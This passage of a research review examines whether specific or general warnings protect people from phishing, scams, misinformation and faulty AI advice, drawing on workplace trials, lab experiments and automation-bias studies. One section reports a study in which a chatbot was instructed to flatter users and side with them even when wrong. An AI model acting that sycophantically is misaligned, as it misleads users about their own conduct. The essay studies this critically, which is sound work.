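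Most of these trials compare inoculation with no message or an irrelevant one, not with a general warning. Lu and colleagues included only studies whose control group received a placebo, no inoculation or no intervention. Biddlestone's control group learned about freezer burn, and the control group in the Instagram study saw no video. So these results can't show whether a bank or a chatbot company should replace "be careful" with an explanation of how manipulation works.

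The network meta-analysis allows a rough indirect comparison, because it also covers accuracy prompts, which remind people to consider whether something is true. A prompt isn't quite general caution, since it needn't mention any danger, but it also gives no instructions for spotting a falsehood. These are the estimated effects of each intervention compared with the control group, with positive figures in the last column meaning more suspicion:

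| Intervention | People who received it | Change in d′ | Increase in suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompts | 1,150 | +0.04 | 0.00 |
| Inoculation | 729 | 0.00 | +0.10 |
| Media literacy training | 5,015 | +0.08 | +0.11 |
| Financial incentives | 1,246 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The d′ estimates for the first three are too close and too uncertain to rank. But inoculation and media literacy training clearly made people more suspicious, while there was no sign that the less specific accuracy prompts did. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the claim about specific messages, although the comparison is indirect and the inoculation group is small.

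Financial incentives were the only intervention that clearly helped people tell true information from false. Paying people doesn't teach them what misinformation looks like, so they must have had some ability, or some willingness to make an effort, that they weren't otherwise using. At least some of them may have lacked a reason to stop and think rather than information about how manipulation works.

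## Trials of phishing and scam training

Many companies send fake phishing emails to their own staff. Employees who click usually see a notice that they failed a test, along with advice on spotting phishing emails. This practice is called embedded training. These tests come closer to measuring protection than most experiments on deepfakes or misinformation, because they record what people do while busy with something else.

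### The UC San Diego Health trial

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed one of the largest trials of embedded training. Between January and October 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large American healthcare organisation, ran eight monthly tests on 19,789 employees, using ten different emails. Employees failed a test if they clicked the link. The organisation randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups, which determined the page they saw after a click.

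| Page after a click | Average failure rate | Median time on page | Sessions finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error page that doesn't mention phishing (control) | 13.8% | – | – |
| General tips on avoiding phishing | 12.2% | 7 seconds | 32.6% |
| Sample phishing email with questions about its warning signs | 11.9% | 0 seconds | 15.6% |
| The email the employee had just clicked on, with its warning signs in red | 12.0% | 10 seconds | 24.2% |
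| Questions about the warning signs in that same email | 12.1% | 6 seconds | 23.5% |

On a simple average across the ten emails, people in the four training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference is too consistent to be chance, but it is much smaller than the differences between emails. A message about resetting an Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about changes to the vacation policy got 30.8%. On the vacation email, the training groups did no better than the control group.

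The results of the four kinds of training were within 0.3 points of each other. Showing people the signs they had missed in the email that fooled them worked no better than giving them a page of general tips. This counts against the idea that more specific cues protect better, but all four pages taught cues of some sort, and no group got only a reminder to be careful.

The 1.7-point figure understates the effect on people who saw a training page. Only employees who clicked were shown one, and by the end of the eight months 56% had clicked at least once. If the pages had no effect on anyone else, the average effect on people who had seen one must have been at least 3 points, which is still modest.

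More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Depending on the page, 37% to 51% lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks scripts may account for some of those. Fatigue doesn't seem to explain the short sessions, because employees finished repeat sessions about as often as first ones (24% versus 23%).

Among employees who saw the interactive pages, those who had finished one had 19% lower odds of failing a later test than those who hadn't. The training may not have caused this difference, because employees could close the pages without finishing them. Those who answered every question were probably more careful than average, and might have clicked on fewer links anyway.

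Ho and colleagues point out that if careful people were more likely to finish the training, those who finished a static page should also have failed less often, and they didn't. This argument is reasonable, but the two kinds of page don't select for the same people, because employees could finish a static page by clicking a button at the bottom but had to answer all the questions to finish an interactive one.

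A similar problem affects the most alarming result, that each additional static page an employee finished was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing again. Only employees who fail repeatedly can finish several pages. The analysis adjusted for the number of earlier failures, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

The random assignment also can't show whether finishing the interactive training reduces failures, because too few people finished it. Even if finishing cut failures by 19%, the whole group's average failure rate would fall by less than half a percentage point. A better test would require a randomly chosen group of employees to finish the training.

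Employees also had to take an annual security course, with videos and quizzes that dealt heavily with phishing. Those who had taken it in the past month failed about as often as those whose training was more than a year out of date. The odds of failing even fell by an estimated 0.2% for every 30 days since the course, though this could be chance.

Everyone had to take the course, so the comparison can show only whether recent training helps. A course that protected people permanently would produce the same flat line. Permanent protection seems unlikely, because Ho and colleagues cite studies in which the benefits of security training had disappeared after one month or after four to five months.

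### The lesson or the reminder

The control group at UC San Diego Health got an error page, so its members never learned that they had fallen for a phishing test. The small benefit of training could therefore have come from the advice or just from the unpleasant surprise of learning they had been fooled.

Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, tried to separate the two. In 2021 they worked with a Swiss company that sent 4,554 of its employees three phishing tests over six weeks. Employees failed if they entered login details on the fake website. After failing, some immediately saw a training page that explained how they could have spotted the email. Others were warned the next morning, in a message copied to their manager, that a second failure would mean mandatory training. A third group got both, and a control group got neither. The table covers employees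 who failed at least once.

| Response to a failure | Employees | Failed two tests | Failed all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 13.3% | 0.7% |

The warning email contained no advice on spotting phishing, yet it worked at least as well as the training page, and people who got it clicked on fewer links. Adding the page to the warning made no detectable difference. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people of the threat, and that its content contributes little.

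This finding seriously challenges the claim that specific information protects people better. But the warning did much more than tell people to be careful. It told them they had just made a mistake, threatened them with a chore and informed their boss. Lain and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested a reminder by itself.

The company had also trained its employees on phishing when they joined and every year after that, so the experiment tested whether repeating the cues helps people who have already heard them. If short notices work mainly by reminding people of what they know, they should work well in this company and much worse among people who have never learned the cues.

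The groups were also small enough for chance to affect the results. In another part of the experiment, where employees got their training a day later, 13.7% of those who failed at least once failed two tests, compared with 20.0% in a group that also got the warning. It's hard to see why a warning would make things worse, so this gap is probably noise. If so, the study could also have missed an effect of several points from the training content.

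The same caution applies to the finding that mandatory training didn't help the most susceptible employees. Only about 20 people in the warning-only group failed at least two tests, and two of them failed all three. In the control group, about 40 people failed at least two, and ten of them failed all three. The difference isn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show that mandatory training is useless.

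Interviews with 25 employees, 20 of whom had failed at least two tests, help explain why the page did so little. Almost none had read it. One who had read it already knew the rules it listed, yet had fallen for all three emails. Another described opening messages by reflex: "ah, mail? Ah, link? That's just my way of working." The interviewees were volunteers from about 200 people invited, so they may not be typical, but their accounts are consistent with the ten-second visits in San Diego. Many people who fall for phishing seem to know the cues but fail to use them when an email arrives.

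If attention is the problem, paying people might help, as it did in the pooled misinformation experiments. The Swiss company promised some employees a box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email, but those employees didn't report more emails or fail less often. Few interviewees remembered the offer, though, so this is a weak test of incentives.

An earlier study by Lain and two colleagues followed 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that training made people more likely to fail. The 2024 paper suggests that in studies that found no benefit, the emails may have been too far apart for the reminder to last. That could explain why training didn't help, but not why it did harm. There is a better explanation in the interviews. Some people believed that the training page was a security tool that had just protected them from a real attack, and people who think the company will catch their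 mistakes have less reason to be careful.

### Scam lessons for consumers

Neither workplace trial shows whether training made employees ignore more genuine emails. Two experiments with consumers did measure this, and in both, people caught more scams by becoming less trusting overall.

In *Spot the Scam* (Alberts, Espiritu and Castel, 2026), 214 younger and older Americans judged 24 emails, half of them scams, before and after a lesson. The lesson covered wrong sender addresses, misspellings, urgency, and requests to click a link or share sensitive information. One group only read about these signs, while another also had to find them in three scam emails. A control group looked at the same three emails without learning the signs.

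Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, ran an online experiment with 1,000 people in Kenya, using text messages that had circulated there. Midway through, half the participants saw tips about typos, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN.

The table shows how people judged messages after the lesson. The d′ and c values are approximate because they come from group averages. A lower c means people were more suspicious.

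| Group | Scams caught | Genuine messages called scams | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, no lesson | 67% | 37% | 0.77 | −0.05 |
| US, read the signs | 80% | 46% | 0.94 | −0.37 |
| US, read and practised | 81% | 54% | 0.78 | −0.49 |
| Kenya, no tips | 69% | 29% | 1.05 | 0.03 |
| Kenya, tips | 77% | 38% | 1.04 | −0.22 |

The people who only read the signs ended with a slightly higher d′ than the American control group, but this could be chance, because Alberts and colleagues found no significant change in discrimination in any group. After practising, people mistook more than half of the genuine emails for scams.

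Alberts and colleagues consider this extra caution useful. They compare it to airport security, where a false alarm leads to a bag search but a miss could lead to deaths. But if 10 of every 1,000 emails are scams, people who had practised would catch 1.4 more scams than the control group and wrongly suspect roughly 168 more genuine emails, or 120 for each extra scam caught. Whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on whether people check doubtful emails or just delete them.

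The Kenyan experiment may help explain why lists of signs backfire. Two of its four genuine messages contained something that the tips warned about, and the tips made people less accurate only on those two. So part of what looks like blanket suspicion came from people correctly applying the tips to genuine bank and phone company messages that shared features with scams. These companies could improve people's judgement without teaching them anything, by removing these features from their messages.

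That explanation is incomplete, because the tips also helped people catch the one scam that had none of the listed signs. With only one such message, it's hard to say how much general suspicion contributed. Paying half of the participants for correct answers didn't make them more accurate.

In both experiments, the lesson made people more confident but no better at telling scams from genuine messages. Both lessons also listed spelling mistakes as a warning sign, which should become less useful now that any scammer can have a language model write the message.

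More practice that includes genuine messages might work better. Alberts and colleagues modelled their experiment on one by Robb and Wendel (2023), which compared general tips with more active kinds of training. People who worked most closely with both scam and genuine emails became better at labelling scams than a passive control group. *People Can Spot a Scam After Seeing Fakes*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, describes what appears to be the same trial, with over 1,000 people. It reports that practice on simulated emails was the only one of four programmes that worked.

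### Practising on scams written by AI

*ScamPilot* (Hoffman, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make practice more realistic. The model plays both a scammer posing as a grandson in trouble and the trusting target. The user watches their chat, advises the target and gets feedback. The researchers randomly assigned 150 Americans to give advice, answer quiz questions about the scammer's tactics, do both, or read an unrelated conversation.

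Everyone then rated 12 new conversations, half of them scams, and said how likely they would be to comply in eight other situations, also half scams. Hoffman and colleagues report that the combined version raised scam recognition by 8% without making people significantly worse at recognising legitimate conversations. In the table, higher scores mean better answers, and the totals add the scores for scam and legitimate items.

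| Version | Scam chats | Genuine chats | Total | Scam situations | Genuine situations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated conversation | 9.28 | 1.35 | 10.63 | 24.91 | 16.82 | 41.73 |
| Quiz | 6.84 | 0.96 | 7.80 | 26.03 | 15.86 | 41.89 |
| Advice | 11.22 | −2.30 | 8.92 | 27.05 | 14.13 | 41.18 |
| Quiz and advice | 10.11 | 0.26 | 10.37 | 26.88 | 15.70 | 42.58 |

The 8% matches the gain on scam situations, from 24.91 to 26.88. The differences between groups on those situations were just short of significant in a second statistical test, which suits this kind of data better. On the new chats, which were closer to what people had practised, no version significantly beat the control.

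The scores on genuine items are less reassuring than the summary suggests. People who used the combined version scored 1.12 points lower on genuine situations than the control group, which cancels more than half of their gain on scams. With fewer than 40 people per group, a real drop of that size wouldn't be statistically significant. The control group also had the highest total score on the chats. ScamPilot may well make people harder to scam, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes them better at telling scams from genuine requests.

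When people have to protect somebody else in the middle of a scam, they mostly give procedural advice. About 57% of the advice users gave was to verify the story, for example by phoning the grandson's father, and 19% was to refuse something, such as sending money. Less than 10% fell into a category that included urging caution.

### Warnings about a particular scam

Scheibe and colleagues (2014) provide better evidence for specific warnings. They tested people whom fraudsters had already deceived, in what the Stanford Center on Longevity's *Forewarning Reduces Fraud Susceptibility in Vulnerable Consumers* describes as a field experiment with a mock phone scam. *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud* (Burke, Kieffer and colleagues, 2021) reports that phone warnings about particular scams made people more resistant to telemarketing schemes two to four weeks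 later. The effect was stronger when the pitch was for the scheme they had been warned about.

This result resembles McGuire's finding that refuting an argument in advance protects best against that same argument. The study also has strengths that most of the others lack, because it tested how people responded to a caller and did so weeks after the warning. A warning about a different scam works rather like general caution for someone about to hear a lottery pitch, so the advantage of the matching warning supports the claim that specific warnings protect better than general ones.

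But a fraud agency can't phone everyone about every scam, and it has to know which scam is coming before it can warn anyone. Past victims may also respond differently from other people. A mock scam can't show whether the warnings also made people hang up on genuine callers.

A more recent field experiment found little benefit from sending people information alone. In *Building Critical Capabilities*, Bird and Mazer (2026) tested practice-based fraud training among mobile money users in Uganda. The training's text messages, when sent on their own, improved people's ability to deal with fraud by only 0.026 standard deviations. Among people who received the training, those who had recently been scammed lost less money, and the others saved more and reported more fraud.

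Both groups also used mobile money more than before. People who had merely become suspicious would probably have used it less, so this is some of the best evidence that training can protect people without putting them off genuine transactions. It is less certain that the two groups benefited differently, because splitting participants into groups can produce patterns by chance.

### Why training does better in the laboratory

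The practice lesson in *Spot the Scam* cut the share of scams that people missed from 33% to 19%. At UC San Diego Health, training cut the share of phishing emails that people clicked on from 13.8% to about 12%. In earlier research, too, training produced large gains among volunteers but small, absent or negative effects in randomised workplace trials.

Part of the gap arises because people in laboratories do the training. Ho and colleagues mention one laboratory study in which participants spent 15 minutes on it. At the hospital, over 90% of visits to the static pages lasted less than a minute. This may not be the main reason for the gap, because the annual course, which employees had to complete, gives little sign that forcing people to read the material would close much of it.

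The test itself probably matters more. Volunteers know that some of the emails are scams, and their only task is to find them. Employees are trying to get through their inbox and haven't been told to look for scams, so they may miss signs that a lesson taught them. This fits what the Swiss employees said about knowing the rules, and it would explain why a reminder that taught them nothing new worked as well as a lesson.

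Researchers also tend to run laboratory tests within minutes of the lesson, when people are most suspicious. If the lesson helps mainly by making people more suspicious, as it did in the American and Kenyan experiments, there is less reason to expect the benefit to last until the next real scam.

Some of the reported success of workplace training was not real. Several earlier studies tracked the same employees over time without an untrained group for comparison. A company that tested its staff with the vacation email and later with the password email would see failures fall from 30.8% to 1.8% even if the training in between had no effect, and could easily credit the training.

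Researchers could separate these explanations by giving employees a full laboratory lesson and then sending them phishing tests at work over the following months. If the employees did well in the laboratory but clicked as often at work as untrained colleagues, better lessons would not solve the problem.

Ho and colleagues think that organisations would benefit more from technical protection than from training. Their examples are physical security keys for logging in and password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These tools work even when users are distracted, but they can't stop someone from wiring money to a scammer who pretends to have kidnapped a person.

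Another option is to help people while they are talking to a scammer. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) describes a language model, trained on scam conversations, that predicts what a scammer would write next and shows the prediction only to the user. If the other person's replies keep matching the predictions, the user has good reason to suspect a scam. Tan and colleagues report that the system substantially improved detection, especially of fake job offers, but that the people most at risk were often the least receptive to help from AI.

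## Experiments with people who rely on AI advice

Unlike deepfakes and scam calls, which come from people who want to deceive, bad AI advice is usually the system's own error. People choose to consult the system, and most of its answers may be right, so the most useful thing to tell them is what it can't do. Describing what it can do might even backfire. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024), in *Trust and reliance on AI*, found that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it, following it even when it contradicted their own assessment and the other information they had.

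Experiments on AI advice measure protection much as experiments on fakes do. Overruling wrong advice counts as a hit, and overruling correct advice counts as a false alarm.

### A number or a general warning

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to play doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each sample had dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined the diagnosis. A simulated AI gave a recommendation for each of 60 samples. It was wrong on ten, all of which had the same mix of colours (40% dark and 60% light in the first experiment). People then classified 25 more samples without the AI, to test whether they had learned to make the same mistake.

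The first experiment tested the effect of reliability information on 175 students. One group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read only that the system offers recommendations to help doctors.

The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, replaced the number with a general warning that AI systems can be biased or wrong. The comparison group read only that such systems can help reduce human error. The AI's mistakes were false positives (calling a healthy sample diseased) for half the participants and false negatives for the other half. The third experiment repeated this with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but worked without the AI.

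The middle column of results covers samples with the opposite mix of colours, where the AI was right.

| Message | Errors where the AI was wrong | Errors on opposite samples | Errors on the first kind, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Exp. 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| Exp. 1: no figure | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| Exp. 2, false positives: warning | 15% | 9% | 14% |
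| Exp. 2, false positives: no warning | 35% | 10% | 31% |
| Exp. 2, false negatives: warning | 19% | 3% | 13% |
| Exp. 2, false negatives: no warning | 24% | 2% | 24% |
| Exp. 3: warning | 32% | 5% | 15% |
| Exp. 3: no warning | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| Exp. 3: warning, never had the AI | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read "20% wrong" made less than half as many errors on the AI's bad cases as people who got no figure. The difference was significant only over the last five of the ten bad cases. By then the group with no figure had begun to rely more on the AI, while the "20% wrong" group had stayed wary. The "80% correct" group fell in between and didn't differ significantly from either.

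"80% correct" and "20% wrong" give the same information, so a real difference in their effects would mean that the wording matters too. The experiment can't show whether there is such a difference. Vicente and Matute cite two earlier studies by Kim and Song in which both wordings made people less likely to accept an AI's suggestions, and neither had a larger effect than the other.

Afterwards, the uninformed group gave the most accurate estimate of how often the AI had been wrong. They estimated 22%, and the true figure was 17%. The "20% wrong" group estimated 27%, and the "80% correct" group estimated 35%. So by the end, the people who followed the most bad advice had a fairly good idea of how often the AI failed. They seem to have lacked the habit of checking each recommendation against the picture.

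The second experiment counts against the simplest form of the claim, that only specific information protects people. The warning did not include an error rate, signs of a bad recommendation or a procedure to follow, yet it cut errors from 35% to 15% when the AI made false positives and from 24% to 19% when it made false negatives. The overall effect was significant, and there was no clear evidence that it depended on the type of mistake. On the opposite samples, where the AI's advice was correct, warned people did about as well as unwarned people, so the warning had not simply turned them against the AI.

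The task was easy, which probably explains much of this. In earlier experiments of the same kind, people working alone got at most 6% of samples wrong. They could see the right answer, so a warning only had to make them look. The Swiss phishing trial suggested something similar about reminders.

In the third experiment, while the AI was on, warned people made errors on 32% of the cases where it gave bad advice, and unwarned people on 35%. That difference could easily be due to chance. Across the second and third experiments combined, the rates were roughly 24% for warned people and 32% for unwarned people, so the warning may well help, but by less than the second experiment suggested.

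The people who never had the AI made errors on only 4% of these samples. On the opposite samples, AI users made fewer errors than people working alone. But over all 60 samples, AI users made about four errors each, whether or not they were warned, while people without the AI made about two. For this task and this AI, not having the AI protected people far better than a warning did.

Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning in the third experiment stopped people from copying the AI's mistake once the AI was off. Their reason is that the warned group's error rate (15%) didn't differ significantly from the rate among people who had never used the AI (6%), while the unwarned group's rate (24%) did. But the effect of the warning is the difference between the warned and unwarned groups, and that wasn't significant.

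The "20% wrong" message cut errors by 16 points, and the general warning cut them by about 12 points and then 3. These results don't support ranking the two messages, because the experiments never gave them to people drawn from the same group. The students who saw the figure were about 18 years old, while the people who saw the warning were mostly older adults online. The AI also failed on a different mix of colours, and the comparison groups read different sentences, one of which praised AI. An inexpensive experiment that randomly assigned people to see the figure, the warning, both or neither would answer the question.

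### Saying where the AI fails

"20% wrong" tells people how often the AI fails but not on which samples. Nobody in these experiments was told that the AI misjudges samples with a particular mix of colours, which was the most useful message available. Someone with time to recheck only ten of the 60 samples would find, on average, fewer than two of the ten bad recommendations by choosing at random, but could check all ten if they knew which samples cause trouble.

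In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle false AI answers and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. They consider it more promising to describe where a system tends to fail, and cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task.

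The evidence is thin, though. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the type of content, so nobody has shown whether users check a legal citation or a drug dose more carefully than a restaurant's opening hours. Someone also has to find out where a system fails before telling users, and a new version may fail in different places.

A system could instead flag its own doubtful answers. UC Irvine (2025) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which a language model's explanations expressed low, medium or high confidence. People trusted answers more when the explanations expressed more confidence, and they judged which answers were reliable better when the wording matched the model's actual confidence. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. Honest wording about uncertainty may therefore help partly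 by giving people a better guide to reliability than length.

Finer detail doesn't always help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was randomly chosen to be good or bad, and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer encouraging them to verify it. Others saw it with the words where the model's uncertainty was highest highlighted, or saw only an argument and had to work out which answer it supported.

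These changes made people follow bad advice less often, but mostly by making them follow any advice less often. Only the disclaimer helped people choose better between the advice and their own answer, and only on the reasoning questions. Highlighting had the least effect on reliance, even though it pointed to particular words.

This counts against the idea that more specific information is always better, but users wanted to know which claims were doubtful, and the highlighting showed where the model was uncertain about which word to use. A model might give "about" and "roughly" similar probabilities, then give a wrong number a high probability. A reader who doesn't know this could check the wrong part.

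The disclaimer may have had mixed results because people could act on it in some tasks but not in others. People can check an argument by rereading the question and testing each step. But many of the jellybeans were hidden behind others in the photograph, so urging people to verify a count of 856 was of little use. The tissue task in Vicente and Matute's experiments was even easier to check than an argument, and the general warning clearly worked there at least once.

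### Warnings on chatbots

The best-known general caution about AI is probably "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested this warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. In each of three cases, the students chose between two diagnoses, then read feedback, attributed to ChatGPT, that argued for the one they had rejected. Half the students saw the warning displayed prominently with the feedback. All of them could then change their answers.

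Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it. This result is less conclusive than the paper's title, which says that such warnings fail, because the plausible effects range from cutting the odds of a change by about half to more than doubling them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice about half as much weight as people typically gave advice in earlier research, which left little room for the warning to lower it further.

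The cases were designed to have features of both diagnoses, so changing one's mind was neither right nor wrong. The trial therefore measured how far students deferred to the AI, and couldn't show whether the warning improved their judgement. There is weak evidence that the warning made them think harder. Among students who kept their diagnosis, 60% of the warned group explained why they disagreed, compared with 51% of the others, a difference just short of significant.

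A disclaimer did better in a classroom experiment cited by Bo and colleagues, where it reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance from a chatbot. A message inside a particular answer may be harder to ignore than a permanent line on the screen, though nobody seems to have compared the two directly.

A larger experiment tried making the permanent line more specific. It concerned sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong. For *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. The chat window carried one of four banners throughout:

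| Banner | Content |
|---|---|
| None | – |
| Basic | The chatbot is AI, not human |
| Sycophancy | It is AI, and may agree with you and validate you even when you are wrong |
| Impact | The same, plus that this has harmed people's relationships and well-being |

The basic banner had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two specific banners made people trust the chatbot less, consider it less objective and feel less inclined to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But they didn't significantly reduce people's belief that they had been in the right, or make them significantly more willing to apologise or make amends. People felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot.

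This is one of the most direct tests of specific wording on a chatbot, and the result is disappointing, though a little less conclusive than the paper's title implies. Ibrahim and colleagues decided beforehand that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter, and that they would count a banner as ineffective only if the data ruled out anything larger. The data don't rule out a larger effect on people's belief that they were in the right. The estimated drops were 0.08 and 0.09, but drops of up to 0.19 and 0.20 are plausible. The estimates are also only slightly smaller than some of the statistically significant drops in trust. The banners may have had a small effect on people's judgement, but the results rule out a large one.

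Every participant talked to a flattering chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much influence there was for a banner to remove. It also couldn't distinguish better judgement from more self-doubt. Some participants were presumably in the right, and a banner that made them doubt it would have looked like a success.

Witte's theory could explain the weak results. The banners describe a threat but don't tell people what to do about it. Someone who reads that the chatbot may flatter them still has to guess how it would have replied without flattery, which is hard. A procedure might be easier to follow, such as asking the chatbot to argue the other person's side before accepting its verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest building something like this into the model, so that it offers several perspectives or asks questions before it takes the user's side.

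### Seeing the machine fail

Research on older kinds of automation suggests that experiencing a failure teaches people something that hearing about failures doesn't. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to supervise a simulated spacecraft's life support system. An automated aid reported faults, diagnosed them and recommended repairs. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and warned them to cross-check it. For half the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

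In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Among students who had only heard that the aid could fail, 80% overlooked the fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen it miss faults in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the gap had almost vanished (22% against 18%), presumably because everyone had seen it fail by then.

So a general warning with an instruction to cross-check did much less than two demonstrations. But seeing the aid miss faults only taught students to watch for missed faults, and didn't make them check its diagnoses more carefully. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the test, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006), students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more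 thoroughly but watched no more closely for missed alarms.

Each group had about a dozen people, so the exact percentages mean little. But the narrow benefit fits McGuire's finding about refuted arguments. A course on chatbots could show students an invented citation, a wrong sum and a flattering reply, because recognising one of these may not help them much with the others.

About a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong, but they either misread the evidence or believed the machine over it. Training that only tells people to check would not have helped these students.

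Studies have found that people who see an AI fail early trust it less afterwards, so Vicente and Matute made sure that their AI gave no bad recommendations in the first ten samples. Most users of a good chatbot will see many correct answers before they notice an error. A course that includes failures would deliberately give them a bad first impression, and they might then avoid a system that would have helped them.

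### Doctors with training and experience

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six invented patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT.

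Doctors given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for doctors given flawed ones. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The flawed recommendations contained errors in only half the cases, so the drop on those cases may have been about twice as large.

This shows that bad advice can still mislead doctors after 20 hours of training. No untrained doctors took part, so the study can't show whether the training helped. The gap also combines two effects. Flawed advice could mislead doctors, and it deprived them of the help that good advice would have given. Even a doctor who spotted and ignored every error might have scored lower than a colleague with correct recommendations.

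Clinical experience seems to give partial protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%. They got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong, even though they knew far more about mammograms than any warning could have taught them.

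Older research is mixed on whether instruction helps. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. But *Check the box!*, a 2023 paper on automation bias in hiring, cites a flight simulation in which people who were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system did better than people who weren't. These findings are compatible if instruction reduces the bias without removing it, which would also fit Vicente and Matute's pooled results, in which warned people did somewhat better than unwarned ones but much worse than people without the AI.

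The flight simulation tested a message about a weakness in people themselves and something they could do about it, whereas most warnings about AI describe only the AI.

### When people trust the AI too little

Most of these experiments measure whether people follow bad advice, but ignoring a good system also leads to mistakes. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 of them and worsened for 26. Both groups reported being influenced by the AI more than students whose accuracy hadn't changed, so students couldn't reliably tell helpful influence from harmful influence. A warning that made them all disregard the AI would have prevented the 65 improvements as well as the 26 declines.

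Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied this problem in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements were true or false and could earn money for accuracy. Many also saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. These estimates were calibrated, meaning that of the statements the AI rated 90% likely to be true, about 90% were.

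A calibrated estimate is about as specific as reliability information can get, because it gives the chance of error in each case. It also makes underuse easy to detect, because it shows how often people would be right if they simply followed the AI. If the AI gives a statement a 95% chance of being true, people who answer "true" will be right 95% of the time, and the same holds for answering "false" when the AI gives it a 5% chance. When the AI was confident, participants were right significantly less often than they would have been by following it, so their own input made the answers worse.

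When people made all the decisions, they were still more accurate with the AI's estimates than without them. A simplified version with three levels, roughly "likely false," "uncertain" and "likely true," worked about as well as the full range. Reliability information may not need to be very precise, as long as it separates strong answers from weak ones.

Agarwal and colleagues then asked why people gave the AI too little weight. They found that participants were overconfident in their own judgement, and so gave it too much weight when it conflicted with the AI's estimates. Distrust of AI was not the main reason, since participants responded to its estimates about as strongly as they should have. Nobody in the experiment was warned about AI, but telling these participants that AI makes mistakes would have lowered their trust in its estimates, which was already about right, without reducing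 their overconfidence.

The same error rate should also lead different people to act differently. Suppose that an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the user's. When it disagrees with a user who is right 95% of the time alone, there is an 83% chance that the user is right. For a user who is right 70% of the time alone, that chance is only 37%. If both are told that the AI is wrong 20% of the time, the first should overrule it and the second should defer to it. People who overrate their own ability may therefore overrule the AI when they should defer to it, even if they know its exact error rate.

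Vicente and Matute's participants were like the first person. They could do the task almost perfectly without help, so they lost almost nothing by doubting the AI. Agarwal's participants were closer to the second person when the AI was confident. This difference may explain most of the apparent conflict between experiments that find too much trust in AI and experiments that find too little. It also means that counting how often people follow an AI when it is wrong isn't enough to show that they over-rely on it. Someone who can't check the answers, and sensibly follows an AI that is right 95% of the time, will also follow it every time it is wrong.

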